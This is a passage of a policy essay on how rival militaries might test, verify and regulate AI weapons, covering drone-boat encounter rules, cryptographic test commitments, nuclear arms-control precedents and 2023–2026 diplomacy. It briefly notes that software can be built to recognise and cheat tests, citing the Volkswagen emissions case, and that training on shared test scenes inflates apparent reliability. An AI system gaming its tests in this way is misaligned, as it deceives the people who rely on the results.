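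If the chance of war that year is 2 per cent, the other country gains by helping if a mistaken attack would do more than about an eighth as much harm as the extra wartime damage. If the chance is 20 per cent, the mistaken attack would have to do more than about 1.2 times as much harm. The case for helping is therefore weakest shortly before a war, when militaries are also most tempted to cut tests. These figures leave out the possibility that a mistaken attack starts the war. Including it would strengthen the case for helping considerably.

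### Whose failures hurt both sides

The earlier distinction between a dud warhead and a false nuclear alarm helps to sort AI systems as well.

| System | Who suffers most when it fails | Rival's interest in making it reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Software that forecasts demand for spare parts | The owner | None |
| Guidance that steers a missile to a chosen target | The owner, and anyone near the point of impact | Usually negative |
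| Target recognition | The owner, civilians and neutral countries | Mixed |
| Armed drones that patrol near the rival's forces | Both sides | Strong |
| Software that recalls weapons or stops an attack | Both sides | Strong |
| Nuclear warning | Both sides | Very strong |

Rival countries each want the other's nuclear warning system to raise fewer false alarms, but a country planning a surprise attack would benefit if the other's system missed it. A country without such plans can safely share what has caused past false alarms, such as sunlight on high clouds, and recommend that software never raise an alarm based on only one kind of sensor. It would be less willing to say exactly what blinds its current satellites.

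When systems operate close to each other, some of the danger comes from how they interact. Two drone boats might each pass their owners' tests and still behave badly together, for instance if each treats the other's evasive turn as the start of an attack. Horowitz and Scharre compare this to financial markets, where even fairly simple trading programs have interacted in unexpected ways. Neither navy can fully test for such interactions alone, because neither has the other's software. They could exchange simplified models of how their boats respond when another vessel approaches, without the rules for combat.

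Leaders also need to be able to halt their drones after agreeing to a ceasefire, but drones that are out of contact may keep fighting. Horowitz and Scharre point to the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought because news of a peace treaty had not yet reached them. Rivals could agree that any armed drone must return home after a fixed time without contact, and that testers must show it does so under jamming. Each side would keep its own time limit secret, since an enemy who knew it could jam the link and wait for the drones to leave.

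Recall functions are a good subject for an early agreement because they add little to a weapon's destructive power. Agreement on target recognition is much harder, because an improvement that stops a rival's drone from mistaking a ferry for a frigate also helps it find frigates.

### Software that changes after the test

Rivals can share testing methods without verifying that the other side uses them. If China publishes a better way to test an image recogniser, the Pentagon can use it whether or not the PLA does. Verification becomes necessary when one side relies on a claim about the other's systems, for example by letting its ships sail closer to drones that its rival says have passed a test.

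Such claims are very hard to check. An inspector can count missile silos, but a drone looks the same after an engineer replaces its software, which may take minutes. Lawfare argues more generally that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing.

Cryptography offers a partial answer. A program called a hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, a kind of fingerprint, and in practice any change to the file produces a different one. Two rivals could use fingerprints to run a fair test:

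1. The visitors write the test scenes, keep them secret and give the owner the fingerprint of the file.
2. The owner chooses the version of the software for the test and gives the visitors its fingerprint.
3. The visitors reveal the scenes, and the software runs on a computer that both sides have inspected.
4. Each side checks that the other's file still matches its fingerprint.

The owner commits to a version of the software before seeing the scenes, so it can't train the software on them, and the visitors can't write harder scenes after learning how the software works. But once the owner has seen the scenes, they are of little use for another test. Suppose a system fails in 5 per cent of new scenes, and its developers have trained it on 600 of the 1,000 scenes in a shared collection. If it gets those 600 right, it will fail in only about 20 of the 1,000, and its failure rate will seem to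 be 2 per cent.

Testing every version with new scenes would take a lot of work. Supporting a failure rate below 1 per cent takes 299 scenes without a failure, so software updated monthly would need 3,588 new scenes a year. With each test, the visitors' choice of scenes would also reveal what they think the owner's software might get wrong.

Inspectors can prove that a particular file passed, but it is harder to confirm after they leave that drones at sea are running the same file. Some chips can report the fingerprint of the software they are running and sign the report with a secret key. However, the inspectors would have to trust the chip's maker, and the owner keeps the drone and has as long as it wants to tamper with it. Cryptographers can also prove that a certain model produced a certain answer without revealing the model, but this takes a lot of computation and doesn't establish that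 the camera's picture was real or that the answer was right.

Software can be designed to cheat even a fair test. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise laboratory emissions tests and run their pollution controls fully only during those tests. Researchers had become suspicious after measuring the cars' exhaust on the road.

The same remedy works for some weapons. As Horowitz and Scharre note, outsiders can see how an autonomous ship behaves even if they can't see its code. A navy that records every encounter with a rival's drones will eventually know how they handle ordinary situations. It will learn much less about rare situations, and almost nothing about a nuclear warning system, whose mistakes outsiders can't see unless they cause an alert.

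### Locks for nuclear weapons

Permissive action links are locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. The United States began installing them on weapons in Europe in the early 1960s because it worried that a rogue officer or an ally's troops might use one of the weapons. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech, partly so that the Soviet Union would hear about them.

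Accounts differ on how much the United States shared with the Soviet Union. RAND writes that it shared the technology, while CSET writes that it offered to. The clearest point is that the United States disclosed the idea. The Soviet Union later used its own locking devices, though it is hard to know how much the American example influenced it.

This was an unusually easy case. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for the United States, and a lock doesn't make a warhead more accurate or powerful. Knowing that locks exist doesn't help anyone open one. The United States also didn't need to inspect Soviet weapons, because Soviet leaders had their own reasons to want control over their officers.

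The closest AI equivalent to a lock on a weapon is probably the recall function. A general description of how to test a recall function would help a rival's leaders control their own drones while revealing little about what the drones can do. A method for testing target recognition is much less like a lock.

### The experiment of 1988

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the treaty took effect only 16 years later, partly because they disagreed about how to measure an explosion. The Soviet Union favoured distant seismometers. The Reagan administration thought these could be wrong by a factor of two, so if they showed 150 kilotons, the true size could be anywhere from 75 to 300. It preferred to bury a cable close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and instruments calculate the size of the explosion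 from how fast the cable shortens. By American estimates this was accurate to within about 30 per cent, which would narrow the range to 115–195 kilotons.

The United States and the Soviet Union settled the matter by trying both methods together. On 17 August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. This Joint Verification Experiment helped negotiators finish new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December.

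The 1990 protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union measure the yield of each other's nuclear tests while limiting what they learned about weapon design. A measuring cable near an explosion can pick up signals that reveal something about the design, so the protocol allowed the host to use a device that blocked those signals without affecting the yield measurement.

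Two navies could run a similar experiment with AI. Each would bring a drone boat to the same stretch of water, and they would take turns approaching the boats with a crewed ship at different speeds and angles. Observers would record how close each boat came and whether it kept to the agreed rules, without seeing its code. The navies might start with unarmed boats, so that observers could learn almost as much about collisions without learning anything about weapons.

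A joint test of a drone boat would prove less than the 1988 nuclear experiment did. The size of an explosion is a single physical quantity that is fixed once the bomb goes off. A drone boat's safety depends on the weather, the other vessels and its software version, so it could behave differently the day after a test. The nuclear experts were also checking a limit that their governments had already accepted, while countries have not yet agreed on what tests an AI weapon should have to pass.

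Such cooperation depends heavily on politics. American and Chinese nuclear laboratories exchanged security techniques in the 1990s, until American allegations of Chinese espionage helped end the work. Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that when nuclear cooperation began, China was a latecomer and "eager to learn" while the United States was far ahead. Domestic critics can easily attack such an unequal exchange as a gift to a rival. The leading side may still benefit, and in more than safety. Former officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that AI talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China presumably gets similar insight into the United States.

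In 2016 the two countries opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing. Official cooperation there has since broken down, but NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, helped hold unofficial talks at the centre in July 2026. Contacts between experts can continue after those between governments end, which is useful if the governments later want to resume cooperation.

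### What NATO allies share

NATO members have gone much further with each other. They write common standards on subjects ranging from fuel to explosives safety, and each country decides whether to adopt a standard and with what reservations. Under one agreement, a government's inspectors can check a factory on behalf of an ally that is buying from it.

Rifle ammunition is a good example of shared testing standards. Test centres fire cartridges from different manufacturers through chosen weapons and measure the cartridges' pressure and speed and whether the weapons keep working. Cartridges that qualify can carry a NATO mark, so soldiers from one country can use another's ammunition. This example covers most of what rivals might share, from vocabulary and methods to minimum requirements, results and joint tests.

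Allies accept shared testing standards because they suffer from each other's failures. In 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. An ally that supplies bad equipment also loses sales and trust, whereas a rival may benefit from faking a test.

Standards for AI are far less developed. Unlike a cartridge, an AI model may change several times in the year after it passes a test. NATO adopted principles for responsible military AI, including reliability, in 2021, and in 2024 set out to build an alliance-wide system for testing AI. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) urges Washington to share AI models, technical standards and testing practices with its allies, and to change the rules that still prevent it from sharing technology even with close allies.

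## Declarations, incident agreements and other confidence-building measures

Rivals that won't show each other their test results can still agree on how their forces should behave when they meet. Diplomats call such agreements confidence-building measures, a term that also covers notifications, data exchanges and hotlines. These measures make accidents and misreadings less likely without limiting anyone's forces. According to Lawfare, governments have returned to them as treaties have become harder to conclude. Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney argued early on for using them to manage the risks of military AI in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Most of these measures deal with weapons already in service. It is less clear that any would persuade a military to keep testing a system it wanted to field.

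### The Incidents at Sea agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other at close range, cut across each other's bows and aimed their guns at each other. In May 1967 the US destroyer Walker scraped two Soviet ships in two days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. Neither government wanted a collision to start a war, so their navies negotiated rules. The State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas* records that the agreement entered into force on the day the two countries signed it in Moscow, 25 May 1972.

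Captains had to stay well clear of the other side's ships and follow the international collision regulations. They could not hinder a formation, or a ship that was launching aircraft. A ship watching another had to keep far enough away not to endanger it, and ships near each other had to use agreed signals. Captains could not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at passing ships, and pilots could not practise attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them. Each side had to give three to five days' notice of any activity at sea that would endanger ships or aircraft. A 1973 protocol extended some of this protection to civilian ships.

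When something went wrong, the navies exchanged information through their attachés, usually without involving ministers. Once a year, delegations led by admirals met in Washington or Moscow to review the incidents. The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when much other contact between the two governments stopped. Naval officers on both sides had a professional interest in avoiding collisions, and the meetings gave them a chance to act on it.

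John Lehman, then US Navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. He was a hawk who wanted a much larger fleet to confront the Soviet Union, so he had little reason to overstate the benefits of an agreement with it. Incidents remained rarer in the early 1980s, when relations were terrible and both fleets were active. The better relations at the time of signing can't explain that, though they alone might have made captains on both sides more careful for a few years.

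The rules did not cover submerged submarines, and in March 1984 a Soviet submarine collided with the carrier Kitty Hawk. They also could not settle a political dispute. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, because the Soviet Union denied that the Americans had a right to sail through its territorial waters.

The agreement reduced the danger from ships and aircraft already in service. It did not make either navy test its weapons for longer, and was not meant to.

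### A version for machines

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the 1972 agreement. It would be a forum for countries to share information about the deployment of military systems that use machine learning, and he thinks it could build on existing US-Chinese talks about maritime incidents. A paper he wrote with Scharre for CNAS cites the 1972 agreement as evidence that enemies can cooperate to avoid miscalculation. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) applies the idea to uncrewed systems in the Indo-Pacific, where most militaries have little experience operating them.

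The idea is still at an early stage. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a workshop that followed a $100,000 grant to study whether such an agreement was feasible. One participant thought those present had spent more hours on the subject that day than anyone had before. There is no agreed text, but the clauses of the 1972 agreement suggest what one might contain.

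| Rule in 1972 | Possible rule for drones | What a rival could check |
|---|---|---|
| Stay well clear of other ships | Keep a set distance that increases with speed | Radar tracks |
| Do not hinder formations or ships launching aircraft | Give these ships priority and turn away on request | Radar tracks and recorded signals |
| Use agreed signals | Broadcast that no crew is aboard, and obey a standard "keep away" signal | Radio recordings |
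| Do not simulate attacks | Keep weapons stowed, and never head straight for a crewed ship at speed | Video |
| Give three to five days' notice of dangerous activity | Announce where armed drones will train | Published notices |
| Exchange information about incidents | Report malfunctions that endangered the other side, and confirm when engineers have fixed them | How the same type of drone behaves later |
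| Review incidents every year | Meet more often, and after major software updates | Whether the meetings take place |

None of these rules requires access to the other side's software. The 1972 rules covered what a ship did, so neither navy needed to know what its captain was thinking. A drone boat that passes 100 metres from a destroyer breaks a 500-metre rule whether the cause was a bad sensor, a badly trained model or an order from its owner. Rules of this kind avoid most of the difficulty of proving which version of a program a drone is running.

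Software needs more precise rules than captains do. Soviet negotiators wanted fixed minimum distances in 1972, but the Americans preferred to rely on seamanship, and the agreement sets none. A programmer can't write "well clear" into a drone boat's controls without choosing a number. At 30 knots a boat covers 500 metres in about 32 seconds, which may be too little time for a crew to work out whether it is attacking. A rule that kept boats at least a minute away would set the distance at about 930 metres at that speed. An aggressive captain would then also know exactly how close he could get before the drone had to turn, so he could herd it away from an area by sailing at it.

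This measure is the most likely to affect testing before a system enters service, because it would give testers something specific to check. To show at 95 per cent confidence that a boat breaks the distance rule less than once in 500 encounters, they would need 1,497 encounters without a violation. Most of these could be simulated if enough trials at sea confirmed that the simulation was accurate. If a navy skipped this work, any violations would first come to light during encounters with its rival, and an admiral would have to explain them at the next review. But the agreement would cover only peacetime encounters, and a boat that always kept its distance could still be unable to tell a ferry from a warship.

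The agreement could also discourage early fielding by making war seem less likely. In the earlier worked example, testing becomes the better choice if the agreement lowers an official's estimate of the chance of war before the test ends from 85 to 75 per cent. But peacetime estimates are rarely that high, and at lower estimates testing is already the better choice. An official who cuts a test when war is unlikely is probably responding to a deadline or a budget, and rules about the distance between ships wouldn't change those.

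### What the 2023 declaration asks of testers

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published a revised version that November. The declaration is not legally binding. Sixty countries have endorsed it, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, but China and Russia have not.

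Several of its ten measures deal directly with testing and its purpose:

- Each system should have explicit, well-defined uses.
- It should undergo "appropriate and rigorous testing" for those uses throughout its life.
- If a system keeps learning or receives updates, its owner should check that critical safety features have not deteriorated.
- Operators should be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off.
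- Senior officials should oversee uses with serious consequences, and staff should be able to audit the methods and data behind a system.

The declaration covers decision-support software as well as weapons, so on paper it applies to target-recommendation programs that the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 may leave out. Its clause on updates addresses a problem that older testing rules hardly considered. An official who followed the whole text in good faith would delay fielding some systems.

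The word "appropriate", however, lets each government decide how much testing to do. The declaration sets no maximum failure rate or minimum number of trials, and it doesn't require anyone to publish the results or let another country check them. A military could run 30 trials or 30,000 and call either number appropriate. American officials based much of the text on existing Pentagon requirements, so it added little to American policy. It may have been more useful to small militaries that had no testing policy for AI and could now copy one.

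US support is harder to judge in December 2026. The Trump administration doesn't appear to have withdrawn from the declaration, and its diplomats still prefer voluntary norms to a treaty. But it has done little publicly to promote the declaration, and in February 2026 it declined to sign a newer text that covers many of the same issues.

### From The Hague to A Coruña

That newer text came from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started to bring together governments, companies and researchers. The American declaration was launched at the first summit but is a separate document.

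| Summit | Text | Support | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to action | About 60 countries | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for action | About 60 countries | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 20 principles | 35 of 85 countries present | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

Russia was not invited to The Hague and has endorsed none of the three. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine were among the 35 countries that signed at A Coruña. The principles they signed included human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and robust testing. The principles also called for countries to share information about how they oversee military AI, as far as national security allowed.

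The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said at A Coruña that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to handicap themselves against their adversaries. The texts don't resolve this dilemma, in which each side does better by breaking a promise whatever the other does. A promise helps only if breaking it carries a penalty, and the penalty for breaking these is very small. But if Horowitz is right that testing also makes weapons work better, the dilemma is milder than Brekelmans suggested, because a country that tests gets part of the benefit whatever its rival does.

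The summits have probably been more useful as meetings than as sources of rules. An official from a country with no test range can learn at a summit how another country checks its software. But support fell in 2026, which suggests that even general language about testing has become harder to agree on, and the two countries whose rivalry matters most are not among the supporters.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

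Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also said that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The first version of the American declaration had contained a similar nuclear commitment, but the United States dropped it from the revised text in November 2023. The Lima statement revived the idea with China, the country whose agreement Washington most wanted.

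The statement was easy to agree on because neither president gave up anything he was known to be planning. It still has value because it gives later officials in both countries a reason to refuse anyone who proposes automating a launch. If either country ever felt pressure to automate its retaliation for fear of a first strike, the statement could affect the decision to field such a system.

The Lima statement does not cover the systems that inform a decision to launch. A president who keeps full control of the launch order may still rely on software that detects missiles or estimates how many are coming. Oko's false alarm in 1983 and the American one in 1980 both reached a person, so both would have been consistent with the statement. A military could field a warning system before testing it properly and still keep its promise, provided a person made the final decision.

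In December 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, by 152 votes to 4. A year later it adopted one on AI in the military domain more broadly and asked for governments' views on the opportunities and risks. The Assembly can't require a country to test anything, but its votes show where governments stand. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons and against the 2025 one.

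### The talks in Geneva

Since 2014 governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and mines. The parties decide by consensus, so a single objector can block a decision. In 2019 they agreed on eleven guiding principles. One is that risk assessment should be part of designing, developing, testing and deploying any weapon that uses emerging technology, but it doesn't specify what a good assessment involves.

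The UN arms review conference ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026, after overnight negotiations, without authorising talks on an autonomous weapons treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of governmental experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "international instrument", and that the parties will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported one or were open to negotiating it.

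The United States wanted voluntary norms first. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons, and cited its earlier paper asking the experts to balance humanitarian concerns against countries' defence interests. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the watered-down text to opposition from such large arms producers. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026). The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward (statement reproduced in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

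Both descriptions are fair. The experts now have a mandate to draft an instrument, but it cannot affect any weapon that a military fields before the end of 2028. Even after that, a binding protocol would apply only to the countries that accepted it.

The same convention has changed a fielding decision before. In 1995 its parties banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. During the negotiations, the Pentagon adopted its own policy against such weapons, and that autumn it cancelled an Army laser that could have been used this way. The laser never reached troops in quantity. Domestic campaigning and the negotiations both contributed to this outcome.

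*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) helps explain why that success may be hard to repeat. Countries are more willing to restrict a weapon when it seems horrible compared with its military value. An agreement is also more practical when countries can define the limit clearly and check compliance, and when few of them need to sign. Blinding lasers were horrible and not very useful, and the ban was easy to define. But many militaries expect autonomous weapons to be extremely useful, and nobody has found an easy way to check their software.

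A binding protocol could affect early fielding more than any of the other measures. It might prohibit weapons whose effects their users can't adequately predict, and a military would then need test evidence to show that a weapon was legal. The paper also points out that partly successful agreements can still improve stability and protect civilians, so a protocol could be useful even without one or two large powers. But if a military expected its main rival to stay outside, its officials could easily argue against signing.

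### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Lawfare reports that Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start talks between their governments on AI, at a meeting that also reopened military contacts. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The dialogue that Trump and Xi began in September 2026 is therefore a second attempt, though Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls it the first.

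Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), China's account of the US-China summit in Washington, lists the AI dialogue, with a further exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about "AI incidents". The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The statement gives few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), and it doesn't define an AI incident. The term could mean a cyberattack by a runaway AI agent, a collision between drones, or both.

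On 19 November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He insisted that this had "nothing to do with competition" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

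The understanding goes further than the Lima statement because it isn't limited to nuclear weapons. Its scope also depends heavily on what counts as "major". Launching an invasion is plainly a major action, but a drone patrol that fires on a coastguard ship might be recognised as one only afterwards. Like PLA Daily's rule that a commander must decide, the understanding sets no standard for testing the software.

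An incident channel could be very useful after an accident. Suppose an American drone boat rams a Chinese patrol ship, and analysts in Beijing think there is a 30 per cent chance that it was deliberate. Washington sends a message blaming a malfunction. If Washington would always send that message, even after a deliberate attack, the analysts should not change their estimate. If it would always send the message after an accident but only half the time after a deliberate attack, their estimate should fall to about 18 per cent. Regular meetings at which both sides produce recordings make lies riskier and honest messages more believable, which is one reason to copy the 1972 reviews as well as the hotline.

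A communication channel also has to stay open when relations are bad, because that is when it is most needed. In August 2022 China suspended talks on maritime safety in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. China has tended to cancel contacts to show displeasure, whereas Soviet admirals generally kept their appointments during crises.

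These arrangements would not stop either military from fielding a system early. A reliable channel might even make early fielding slightly easier, since an official could argue that an accident would be less dangerous if the two sides could explain it. The planned exchange on methods for testing advanced models addresses the problem more directly, but it doesn't oblige either side to use the methods on weapons.

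### Who gains from a voluntary promise

Supporters of voluntary texts reply that their effect is mostly domestic. A test engineer whose commander wants a drone in three weeks has a stronger case for rigorous testing if her government has promised it to sixty other governments. Legislators can ask ministers how they are keeping the promise. An ally can ask for test evidence before it lets the drone operate from its bases, which gives the commander a practical reason to produce some.

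I find this plausible, but the American evidence for it is weak. GAO's survey showed that even the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI don't reach all of its projects, and an international declaration is unlikely to do better. An engineer could cite such a declaration in an argument but couldn't use it to stop a waiver from Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board.

Critics argue that voluntary declarations constrain cautious countries most. Suppose two rivals both promise rigorous testing, and one adds six months to its programme while the other changes nothing. The first has lost six months and can't prove that its rival cheated, and its officials who opposed the promise will point this out at the next budget hearing. Countries that expect to keep such promises may therefore avoid making them, which is one possible explanation for why so few countries signed at A Coruña.

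The complaint applies less to rules about encounters. If a rival's drones stop keeping their distance, a navy will know within a day and can respond in kind, so neither side has to go on being careful alone. By contrast, the navy may never learn that a rival has stopped testing. The texts are also vague enough that few governments would add six months of testing because of them, and a cautious government that did so would get a better-tested weapon. Keeping the promise would hurt that government most if war broke out during those months.
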